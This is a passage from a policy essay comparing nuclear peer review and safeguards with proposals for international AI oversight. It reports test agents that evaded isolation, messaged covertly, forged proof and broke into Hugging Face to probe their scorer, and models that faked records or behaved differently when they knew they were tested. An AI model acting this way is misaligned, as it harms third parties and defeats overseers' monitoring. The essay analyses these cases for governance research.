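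The reviewers had identified at least one weakness that Japan did not address. Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator, told the Associated Press (2016) that the 2007 team had raised problems with Japan's inspection system and that Japan never took action. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan complained after the accident that the review's scope had been limited and that the government had still not applied for a follow-up. In January 2016 another IAEA team told Japan's new regulator to strengthen its inspections. This time Japan hosted a follow-up, in January 2020 (IAEA, *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to Japan*, 2020).

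Better inspections might have made TEPCO more careful, but they probably would not have prevented the flooding. Inspectors mostly check whether a plant complies with the rules, and the tsunami was much higher than the plant's design allowed for. The 2007 team was assessing the regulator, not the flood defences of individual plants. It visited one TEPCO plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, which a strong earthquake hit the following month, before the report came out. Even so, none of the five priority recommendations mentioned earthquakes or tsunamis. An OSART mission to Fukushima might not have helped either, since the IAEA does not intend these missions as design reviews.

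Fukushima therefore combined three kinds of failure. The 2007 review did not cover the plant's tsunami defences. Japan ignored the advice on inspections. The review did cover the regulator's independence, but the reviewers did not make it a priority. They praised the framework as a whole, and a government could have accurately quoted that praise to reassure its neighbours.

### Secrecy and *Critical Mass*

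In a dispute that began in 1984, American courts considered the argument that private reviews encourage candour. The Critical Mass Energy Project, part of the campaign group Public Citizen, asked the NRC under the Freedom of Information Act for INPO reports analysing incidents and other operating problems. These reports were separate from INPO's evaluations of whole plants. INPO gave the reports to the NRC voluntarily, on condition that the NRC would not pass them on without INPO's consent.

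INPO and the NRC argued that employees would be less candid if the public could read the results, because they might fear embarrassing a colleague or worry that outsiders would take a speculative remark out of context. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1991), three D.C. Circuit judges accepted that this would be a good reason for secrecy, but the only evidence they found for it came from officials of the two organisations that wanted to withhold the reports. No working-level employee had testified.

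The judges also doubted that employees knew or cared who would read their comments. INPO already sent the reports to every American nuclear utility, some foreign ones, suppliers and an insurer. The reports did not name their sources, although an INPO executive said an informed reader might sometimes guess who they were.

The judges sent the case back to a lower court for better evidence, but the full appeals court then reheard it. In August 1992 it ruled for the NRC by seven votes to four, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992). The ruling, the D.C. Circuit's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1992), held that information given to the government voluntarily is confidential if the provider would not customarily make it public. INPO therefore no longer had to prove that secrecy made employees more candid. In 2019 the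 Supreme Court protected business information further by dropping a test based on competitive harm, according to Crowell & Moring's *Impact of 2019 FOIA Litigation on Private Parties* (2020).

The argument about candour is plausible, but the case did not establish it. Peach Bottom gives some reason to doubt it, because confidential evaluations there had not revealed that operators were sleeping on duty. The harm from secrecy is easier to see. In September 1988, after months of failing to persuade Philadelphia Electric to hand over information, Pennsylvania's governor ordered the company and INPO to release files on Peach Bottom. The company appealed.

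Reviewers can share their findings beyond the operator without publishing everything. INPO sent its incident reports to the NRC, and Philadelphia Electric's insurer received the plant evaluations. Both could act on a problem without making an employee's comments public. But everyone else still has to trust them to act, and nobody closed Peach Bottom until it had received bad evaluations for more than two years.

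### Start-ups outside INPO

INPO membership is voluntary, and in April 2026 Camacho reported that several start-ups developing new reactors were reluctant to join. Nine companies were in a US Department of Energy pilot programme that aimed to have new reactors sustaining a nuclear reaction by 4 July. Only one of them, Natura Resources, belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers.

Of the other eight companies, Oklo hoped to join as early as that year. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said they might join but made no commitment. Two responded without saying whether they planned to join, and two did not reply. INPO's supplier programme had 11 reactor developers in total, and INPO had signed non-disclosure agreements with seven more companies.

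Some of the hesitation is reasonable. INPO developed its methods for large conventional reactors, and many of the start-ups want to build much smaller ones. An adviser to Aalo said it was too early to commit because the company didn't yet know how the NRC would oversee commercial microreactors. Place told Gallier that developers also wanted to protect their intellectual property. Another reason, according to Devanney, is that the big utilities control INPO and have little incentive to welcome new competitors.

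The start-ups also face less pressure than the utilities did after Three Mile Island. Most have never built a reactor, so they have no output to lose and have not seen INPO's advice save them money. The Department of Energy authorises those in the pilot programme, and INPO has historically had little involvement with the design and operation of reactors at the department's sites. In January 2026 Place said INPO had not yet decided what support to offer there.

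Insurance may bring more start-ups into INPO once they have reactors to cover. An accident at a start-up's reactor could damage the whole industry's reputation, but until start-ups join, INPO cannot make them accept evaluators or make their chief executives answer to those of other operators. Improving its reviews would not solve this problem. Voluntary membership became universal among companies that already had expensive plants at stake, and start-ups do not yet have as much to lose.

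The NRC may soon rely more heavily on the industry's own efforts. Its chair, Ho Nieh, has defended a plan for fewer inspections at power plants by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. He considers INPO's reviews far more intrusive than the NRC's own. The existing plants may have a strong safety culture, but they built their record under a regulator that was willing to keep Peach Bottom closed for two years.

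## What calls for an IAEA for AI ask for

Nuclear peer review in the United States worked best when backed by a regulator that could close plants. Many people who call for "an IAEA for AI" seem to want a body like that regulator, although the IAEA cannot close plants for safety reasons.

### OpenAI's list of powers

The best-known call is OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They thought AI might exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. They argued that "something like an IAEA" would eventually have to oversee every project above a certain level of capability or computing power. The powers they proposed for it fall under several different functions in the nuclear field.

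| What OpenAI asked for | Nearest nuclear function | What the IAEA can do |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect systems | Safeguards or safety review | Inspect nuclear material by right, but review a reactor's safety only on request |
| Require audits | Safety review | Audit a state's material accounts by right, but not an operator's safety |
| Test compliance with safety standards | Safety review | Write the standards, and compare a plant or regulator with them on request |
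| Restrict deployment | Licensing by a national regulator | Nothing |
| Restrict levels of security | Security | Issue guidance, and advise on request |
| Track computing power and energy use | Safeguards | Track nuclear material by right |

The IAEA can therefore insist on inspections and audits to check for diversion, but OpenAI mainly wanted them for safety. An agency with all these powers would be an international version of the NRC. The nearest precedents are the world authority proposed in 1946, which was never created, and the safety inspections that the IAEA authorized itself to do in 1960 but hardly ever carried out. The proposal may still be a good one, but the name "IAEA for AI" suggests that states have already accepted something similar, and in fact they have repeatedly refused to.

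Unlike the other items on the list, tracking computing power would help the agency find the projects it was supposed to inspect. Nuclear safety reviewers have rarely needed such help, because a power station is hard to hide and its operator has little reason to try.

Altman asked for something vaguer at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He said an organisation similar to the IAEA could coordinate AI regulation, according to AFP's *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation* (2026). NDTV quotes him as saying that it should be able to "rapidly respond to changing circumstances". The IAEA is an odd model for speed, given that the parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety took 14 months to agree on a non-binding declaration after Switzerland proposed its amendment.

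### What governments have asked for

In September 2026 a group of national leaders published a joint statement (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They were worried by recent cases of AI systems getting round safeguards in tests and breaking into real computer systems. By 22 September the leaders or ministers of 21 countries and the president of the European Commission had signed it, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

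The leaders want companies to adopt safety protocols that include compulsory testing before they release a model, and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to expertise. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

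Most of these requests concern safety, and several have nuclear counterparts that states already accept. The IAEA writes safety standards, for example, and runs a system for reporting incidents at nuclear plants. The term "verification" is ambiguous. It could mean checking that a known company had tested its model properly, which is a safety review and requires access to staff and records. It could also mean checking that no country was secretly training a model above the threshold. That is much closer to safeguards, and the institution would need a way of finding undeclared data centres. The vague wording probably made it easier for 21 governments to agree.

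The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September. That day, President Trump told the UN that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI, as ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports.

France signed a declaration in November with five other governments, ten companies and several research and campaign groups. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories will develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Those authorities would oversee compliance, with help from independent evaluators.

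This is close to how the world handles reactor safety, with shared standards, national regulators and outside reviewers but no international inspectors. It is more open in one respect, because the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, while WANO keeps its reports private. The obvious gap is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed but the American government, which would have to act as their national authority, did not.

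### What the heads of AI companies have asked for

In the summer of 2026, Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all three plans call for independent outsiders to test models before release, and for a single body led by the United States to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to models it considers too dangerous. Amodei wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block a release.

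These plans are for a national regulator, though it might later acquire an international role. In September OpenAI said it was also working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). That body was modeled on a self-regulatory body that oversees American brokers and investment firms, so its nearest nuclear equivalent is INPO.

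Amodei (2026) went further that month in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that outside evaluators work inside each frontier developer with the same kind of access as employees. They would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. This is safety review, but far more intrusive than an OSART mission, which lasts two and a half weeks. The essay cites bank supervisors as a precedent.

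The essay also proposes that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". That last step might involve something like safeguards.

At the UN Security Council on 23 September, Altman called for international standards, fast and accurate incident reporting, and secure channels for sharing information about incidents, none of which requires inspectors. Rivals may find incident reporting the easiest part to accept, as they did with nuclear accidents after Chernobyl. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says the White House has already taken steps to set up an incident hotline with China.

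The company heads' latest proposals, from the end of November, include limits on AI itself. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, developers would agree on the limits and would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

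Amodei proposed American legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also require a 60-to-90-day pause before a company used a new model to develop the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). He suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture.

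A regulator with legal powers could enforce such limits within one country. Enforcing them between rival countries is harder, because a country that secretly exceeded a limit could gain a lead over those that kept to it. Each side would want to check for cheating, and visiting only the developers it already knew about would not be enough.

### Two academic designs

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out a fuller design, in which an International AI Agency would promote research, share the benefits of AI, develop safeguards and monitor compliance. It would start by running evaluations and building up the existing network of national AI safety institutes, and would only later try out data centre inspections. States could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI.

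Belfield calls the agency's rules safeguards, but certifying a country's regulation is more like an IRRS mission with a penalty attached. The design comes closer to nuclear safeguards where it deals with secret training runs. For example, Belfield suggests that national auditors send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that replies too late may be busy with an unreported run. The auditor does not learn what the chip was computing, so the check protects secrets better than most inspections would.

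The supply of chips also gives this agency the kind of leverage that the IAEA lost when the United States and the Soviet Union supplied other countries directly. Belfield notes that many of the steps in making AI chips are each carried out by only one to three companies, compared with six to 59 manufacturers for each of the sensitive nuclear goods that exporting countries control. The agency's backers could therefore offer chips that are hard to get elsewhere. But the offer would mean little to China if the United States kept its chip export controls whatever China did, and Amodei wants to keep them.

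Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement much closer to pure safeguards. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and restricts dangerous research. Verification is central because the parties do not trust each other.

The table shows the main requests in each proposal. A dash means that the function is not among them.

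| Proposal | Checking for diversion | Safety standards | Safety review | Security | Promoting peaceful use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Track computing power and energy | Test compliance | Inspections and compulsory audits | Restrict security levels | – |
| 21 countries and the Commission | Possibly, under "verification" | Common standards | Compulsory tests and independent evaluation | – | Expertise for every region |
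| Paris declaration | – | Common framework | Outside evaluators under national authorities | Reduce misuse, such as cyberattacks | Shared testing tools |
| Altman at the UN | – | International standards | Incident reporting | – | – |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Verify any deal with authoritarian states | Common standards among democracies | Evaluators inside each company | – | – |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Needed if rival states adopt the limits | Shared standards | Safeguards before each step up | – | – |
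| Belfield | Look for secret training runs | Harmonise national rules | Certify national regulation | Protect models from theft, through national rules | Share research and benefits |
| Scher and colleagues | Verify limits on training | – | – | – | Keep today's safe uses available |

Almost every proposal includes safety standards and some kind of safety review. Checks for diversion appear mainly in proposals whose authors expect rival states to take part. The power to stop a release fits none of the five columns, because no international nuclear body has an equivalent power.

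### What the critics' objections hit

Critics of these proposals usually argue that AI is too different from nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collects the critics' objections. The objections do not all apply to the same function, and some barely apply to safety review.

One of the critics, Stewart, objects that AI is digital and hard to detect. This is a serious problem for safeguards. Diverting plutonium leaves a gap in the accounts, but copying a model does not, because the original stays where it was.

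Supporters of AI safeguards therefore prefer to count chips. According to Belfield, several governments have used 10^26 calculations as the threshold for giving a training run extra scrutiny. One of Nvidia's H100 chips can do roughly 10^15 calculations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, 100,000 chips would reach the threshold in about 29 days, and 10,000 chips in about nine and a half months. A run of this size is hard to hide, but the threshold will become less meaningful over time, unlike the one for plutonium, because better methods let developers get the same capability from fewer calculations. Belfield accepts that large advances in these methods, or in training across scattered sites, would weaken the case for the scheme.

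Stewart's objection hardly matters when a safety reviewer visits a known developer, because the reviewer doesn't need to detect anything hidden, but it is very important if the same visit is also expected to rule out a secret project.

Kaushik, Sepasspour, and Klyman and Piliero all object that AI is a general-purpose technology, while nuclear weapons are one narrow class of weapon. This too is mainly a problem for safeguards, since a hospital and an army can use the same model and inspectors would struggle to tell when someone had diverted it. The problem is smaller for safety review, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses where a power reactor has one, which makes it harder to argue that the model is safe for a stated use.

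Some of these critics add that private companies do much of the work on AI. That complicates a treaty between states but is a weak objection to peer review, because companies run many of the world's nuclear plants and set up INPO themselves.

Other objections count against safety review at least as much as against safeguards. Boudreaux and colleagues point to disagreement about the risks of AI. States can agree on a limit for different reasons, but reviewers need some shared idea of what is dangerous and which precautions help. Sepasspour stresses how fast and unpredictably AI develops. A state has to request an OSART mission 18 to 24 months ahead, and in that time an AI developer might have replaced the model that caused the concern. These objections are good reasons to review developers often and to begin with loose standards, as the Convention on Nuclear Safety did, but not to give up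 on review.

The political objections are harder to answer. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946 because it looked like an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. They expect rivals to take the same view of any AI proposal that locks in one country's lead. This counts against the company heads' US-led body as a way of reassuring China. Even cooperation on safety depends on some trust. Ding studied American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China and found that sharing the more complex technologies required close technical work in which each side risked exposing sensitive information.

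Hatz defends the nuclear analogy by arguing that much of its value does not depend on how similar AI is to nuclear technology. People can use it to describe rivalry between states, learn from policies that failed and discuss ambitious ideas more easily. This is a fair defence of the research, but negotiators need a closer match because they will use the precedent to argue that other governments have accepted the same thing before.

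### One agency with two jobs

Calls that mix safety with safeguards can be reasonable, since the IAEA does both and an AI agency might need to as well. Few people can evaluate a frontier model, so it would be wasteful for two agencies to compete for them. A register of large data centres would help both safety reviewers and inspectors looking for secret training runs. Promoting peaceful use can also give poorer countries a reason to join, as it did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

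Problems arise when people assume that a power the IAEA has for one function also applies to another. A government might ask for compulsory safety inspections "like the IAEA's" and learn late in the negotiations that the IAEA's compulsory inspections cover only nuclear material. Or a minister might read a favourable safety review of a rival country's best-known developer as evidence that the country has no hidden project. An OSART team does not check whether fuel is missing, and reviewers of an AI company's safety would similarly be unable to tell what was happening in a data centre they did not know about.

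The agency Belfield proposes would promote AI, which would give it a reason to be lenient about AI safety. The IAEA has the same conflict of interest, although the Convention on Nuclear Safety requires states to keep their own regulators free of it.

The most damaging mistake would be to have the same people carry out peer review and safeguards inspection on the same visit. Staff at the Borssele nuclear plant could tell a peer reviewer about unauthorised operating documents knowing that the worst likely result was a recommendation. They would probably have said less to an inspector whose notes could lead to a case before the Security Council.

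## Is AI misalignment more like a reactor accident or a weapons diversion?

Whether AI developers should host peer reviewers or inspectors depends partly on what kind of hazard misalignment is. Two simple arguments give opposite answers.

The argument that misalignment is like a reactor accident is that no developer wants its model to pursue unintended goals, and a developer whose model caused a disaster would suffer too. On this view, developers will welcome good advice, so peer review is enough.

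According to the diversion argument, a model that can do research or break into computers better than people is useful to whoever controls it and a threat to everyone else, and its owner can hide it. Peer review visits would therefore provide little assurance, and inspections would be necessary.

The works Hatz reviewed on domestic AI safety mostly borrow from the regulation of nuclear power, while those on international agreements borrow from safeguards and arms control. Misalignment in a rival country is partly a domestic safety problem and partly a matter for international agreements.

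Both arguments can be true of the same model, because one is about a failure and the other about a capability. Nuclear energy has both problems too, but they are easier to separate, because a reactor can melt down without any plutonium leaving the site, and a state can divert plutonium from a reactor that is working normally. They are harder to separate in AI, because the abilities that would make a misaligned model dangerous also make a well-behaved model valuable.

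### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself over many steps. The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI invited METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, to investigate.

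OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. Each task required an agent to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. But the test designers estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs could not be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant them to work in isolation, but they discovered they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages. In about five days, some 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

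The agents soon worked out how to forge the proof, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained it. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about the scorer. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the forged proof would have passed.

This looks like an accident. Nobody at OpenAI wanted the attack, and agents went on to compromise parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. But the attack also harmed Hugging Face, which had no say in the test. The developer does share the harm, as the accident argument holds, but other people may have much less chance to prevent it.

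There had also been warning signs. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had used the package store to communicate in May and had compromised it in early July, causing an outage. A good peer reviewer visiting in June might have asked what the agents were doing in the package store. But warning signs can be missed, as when the owner of Davis-Besse overlooked signs of corrosion for about four years.

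### How welcome was the advice?

On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details of the attack. OpenAI promised a technical report after its own review but gave no date. Five days later, OpenAI agreed terms with METR.

Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but stayed for six, because OpenAI twice invited them back to examine more data. They read some of about 1,300 transcripts, which record the agents' actions and reasoning, and used AI to analyse the rest. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

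OpenAI was fairly open for a company in a crisis, but it set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The agreed questions covered what the agents had done and why, but not how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how training had produced the behaviour or whether the planned fixes would help. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should include causes and fixes, and could take weeks or months.

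METR therefore examined the agents much more closely than it examined the company. A management audit would focus on the company, to establish who heard about the outage in early July and who decided to go ahead with the tests.

METR also admitted that it had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had affected some judgement calls about drafting and redaction, although it stood by its conclusions. Any reviewer who depends on invitations has the same problem.

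The incident is some evidence that developers welcome advice, at least after something has gone wrong. But a developer that accepts help with isolating its agents may still reject advice to delay its next model by six months, because the delay could put it behind its competitors.

### When carelessness pays

Suppose two rival states, A and B, each decide whether to be careful or lax. The invented numbers below illustrate why good intentions may not be enough.

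With reactors, a state that is lax about safety saves 1, but accidents lower its result by 3 on average and the other state's by 1. Each cell gives A's result, then B's.

| Reactors | B is careful | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 0, 0 | −1, −2 |
| **A is lax** | −2, −1 | −3, −3 |

A does better by being careful whatever B does, because 0 is better than −2 and −1 is better than −3. The same is true of B, so each state can count on the other to try to run its reactors safely. They mainly need to know how to do so, and peer review suits this situation well.

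Suppose the savings and accident losses stay the same for AI, but skipping safety work also lets a state pull ahead. If only one state skips it, the lead adds 4 to that state's payoff and subtracts 4 from its rival's. If both skip it, neither gets a lead.

| AI | B is careful | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 0, 0 | −5, 2 |
| **A is lax** | 2, −5 | −3, −3 |

Now A does better by being lax, whatever B does. A gets 2 instead of 0 if B is careful, and −3 instead of −5 if B is lax. B reasons the same way, so both end up with −3 when they could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Neither state wants an accident, and accidents are just as harmful as before, so the payoffs have changed only because of the lead.

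With these numbers, a state does better by being lax whenever a lead is worth more than 2, which is the harm its carelessness does at home minus what it saves. The harm to the neighbour does not affect the decision. If an AI accident harmed the other state by 3 instead of 1, two lax states would each end up with −5, but both would still choose to be lax.

Verification can change this. Suppose both states promise to be careful and A considers cheating. If B doesn't find out in time, A gets 2. If B does, it will drop its own precautions, and A gets −3. When the chance of timely discovery is *p*, cheating gives A an average of 2(1 − *p*) − 3*p*, or 2 − 5*p*, which is below zero when *p* is above 40 per cent. Checks can therefore deter cheating even if they are far from perfect, but a review that would catch a cheat only one time in ten is not enough.

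### How realistic is the race?

Economists have built more detailed versions of this story. In a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues, summarised in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), developers can cut safety to improve their chance of winning, which encourages their competitors to do the same. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies the prisoner's dilemma to states. It measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that slows down alone becomes less secure. But the formula leaves out the harm an accident would cause, so it assumes much of that conclusion.

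*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competition in which a catastrophic accident at any one company destroys what all of them hoped to win. Three competing companies still race through the most dangerous period in 18 months, whereas they would take 69 months under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit. The chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent in the race and about 4 per cent under the common rule.

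These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. In the scenario, competition for the prize accounts for about 65 per cent of the extra risk, and the rest arises because each company bears only part of the danger it creates. If the race instead carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, competition accounts for 44 per cent. In both cases, developers take extra risk even though the harm would fall on them too.

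Gan also considers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI, so the race in Gan's model stays as fast as before. The audits could still reduce the danger by getting companies to do more safety work. But even if every company raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall only from 75 to about 54 per cent.

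*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds some experimental evidence to the mathematical models. Participants who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponent's previous choices. Governments may behave differently from volunteers in an experiment, but this suggests worrying most about whichever side thinks it is losing.

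Advice can backfire. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which investing in safety can increase the danger because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner.

The race is not inevitable, though. If governments came to believe that the harm to them at home from an AI accident would be 6 instead of 3, caution would again be the better choice whatever the rival did. Good evidence about misalignment could therefore partly substitute for inspectors. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage is hopeful about minimum safety standards for a similar reason, which is that hardly anyone wants AI to go rogue. Audits against those standards could reassure each side that the other was at least doing the basics.

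### What inspectors could and could not see

The diversion argument has weak points too. A state can use plutonium as it wants, but it may not be able to control a misaligned model, so a state that races to build one may endanger itself. That risk should make states more cautious about such models than they are about plutonium, but only if they can tell that a model is misaligned.

Some things are also easier to hide than others. Brundage thinks it may be very feasible to track the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models, because each involves investments of several billion dollars. Tracking the top hundred would be much harder. It could also be very difficult to tell whether a company had disabled an important safety feature because it was slowing efforts to automate AI research.

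That last example shows the main difficulty with treating misalignment like diversion. A rival can look for signs of a secret weapons programme, such as missing material or an unexplained building. To assess the risk of misalignment, it needs to know whether people in a building it already knows about are taking shortcuts, which counting chips would not reveal.

Inspectors also cannot yet measure alignment directly. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) lists several technical problems that researchers would have to solve before countries could show one another that their AI systems had particular properties. An inspector with the right to enter every data centre would still face these problems.

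Inspection also exposes secrets. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) uses this history to argue that better monitoring may not make an AI agreement easier, because the more an inspector can infer from a data centre's records, the less its owner will want to hand over. Daley also points out that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. A side that thinks a lead would be permanent may prefer racing to any agreement.

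Inspectors also have to find cheating early enough for someone to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreed by two countries, one of which is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Both keep installing chips during the pause, so after two years the follower could secretly close the same gap in less than six months. The less time there is to respond, the more monitoring the countries need to deter cheating. In Gan's example, the monitoring needed becomes too expensive to be worthwhile after about 19 months, or 32 months if monitoring costs half as much. By contrast, the safeguards deadline for detecting a diversion of separated plutonium is always one month.

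The payoff tables show that a rival needs a reasonable chance of discovering carelessness in time, so it is too strong to conclude that only inspection would work. For misalignment, the rival would probably need access to test results, incident records and staff, as well as data centres, to have that chance.

### A hazard that may change when watched

An AI model may recognise that it is being tested and act differently. Nuclear peer reviewers and safeguards inspectors both have to allow for people who hide problems, but they do not expect the equipment itself to do so. A reactor's staff may behave better during a review, but inspection does not change how fast pipes corrode or how much plutonium weighs.

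*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick and tentative experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 faced a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions included a sentence mentioning that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence had made little difference to the previous version, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it.

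Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real work, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. A good or bad test result may therefore not carry over to real use.

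Models can also tamper with the evidence. METR found that agents had faked parts of the record in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. These were small trials, and the faking was aimed at the automatic scorer, not people. But METR had so much material that it relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it, and about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of that model. METR said it could not rule out that the model had misled it. Safeguards inspectors avoid this kind of dependence by taking their own measurements.

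This problem may be growing. The UK government's AI Security Institute tracks how easily people can catch AI systems misbehaving. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to catch misbehavior are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

An honest developer could therefore misinform reviewers without knowing it, and a right of access would not by itself correct the error. Reviewers of either kind would need to compare the model's behavior in tests with its behavior in real use, and would need records that the model could not alter.

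### Sorting the hard cases

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the nuclear comparison raises expectations too high and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. That objection is reasonable for most uses of AI, such as screening job applications. But rival states still need a way to handle the few cases that frighten them, and those cases call for different arrangements.

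As with reactors, it helps to ask who gains from the conduct as well as who wants the harm.

| Case | Does anyone want the harm? | Who gains? | Closest nuclear arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | No person does | Nobody, clearly | Prompt warning of accidents, then peer review |
| Someone steals a model's weights | Perhaps the thief | The thief | National security measures, with advice on request |
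| A state knowingly deploys a poorly tested system | No | The state, if it gets ahead | Safety inspection by right |
| A state builds a model for cyberattack | Yes | The state | Safeguards, if there is something to count |

The early-warning treaty that states adopted after Chernobyl is a fitting model for the Hugging Face case, because other companies needed the facts quickly and should not have had to press OpenAI for them. Peer review could then help OpenAI and its competitors avoid a repeat. But if a developer had skimped on isolation to finish its tests sooner, the case would start to resemble the third row of the table.

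The theft of model weights is a security problem that developers want to prevent, so they have good reason to accept advice. They also have good reason to refuse it from a rival country, which could use a list of their weaknesses to steal the weights. Brundage imagines inspectors checking that nobody smuggles weights out on a thumb drive, but a developer would probably trust its own government or an ally with that job first. Once weights are stolen, counting chips becomes less useful, because whoever has the weights can skip the expensive training.

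A state that knowingly deploys a poorly tested system is the hardest case for peer review. A state that is behind in AI could accept a known danger, as the Soviet Union did with its Chernobyl-type reactors, and would have little reason to invite reviewers before deployment. Its rivals would want a right to see the test results in advance and a rule, as in nuclear safeguards, that a state is in breach if it leaves inspectors unable to check its compliance. The nearest nuclear precedent is the IAEA's early power to make safety inspections, which the agency almost never used. States would also have to agree on how much testing is enough, and AI has no agreed threshold like the 8 kg of plutonium used in nuclear safeguards.

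A model built for cyberattack comes closest to diversion, because the state wants the capability and other countries are the targets. But inspectors would struggle to identify one. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out that a nuclear power plant can run without bomb-grade uranium or reprocessing, which gives inspectors a fairly clear line between peaceful and military use, although some countries reprocess fuel for civil purposes. AI has no such line, because a model that finds software flaws for an attacker can also find them for the people who repair the software. OpenAI was testing this ability, with its usual hacking filters switched off, when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Safeguards could help if states agreed to limit something countable, such as the computing power used in training, but a state could not learn from them what its rival intended to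 do with the model.

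## Auditing a developer's safety management instead of its models

A developer's records and staff might reveal whether it is skimping on safety, but counting its chips would not. The IAEA already assesses safety culture at nuclear sites, and researchers cited in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) think audits of AI developers' risk management and safety culture should be common practice too.

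### What an auditor would look for

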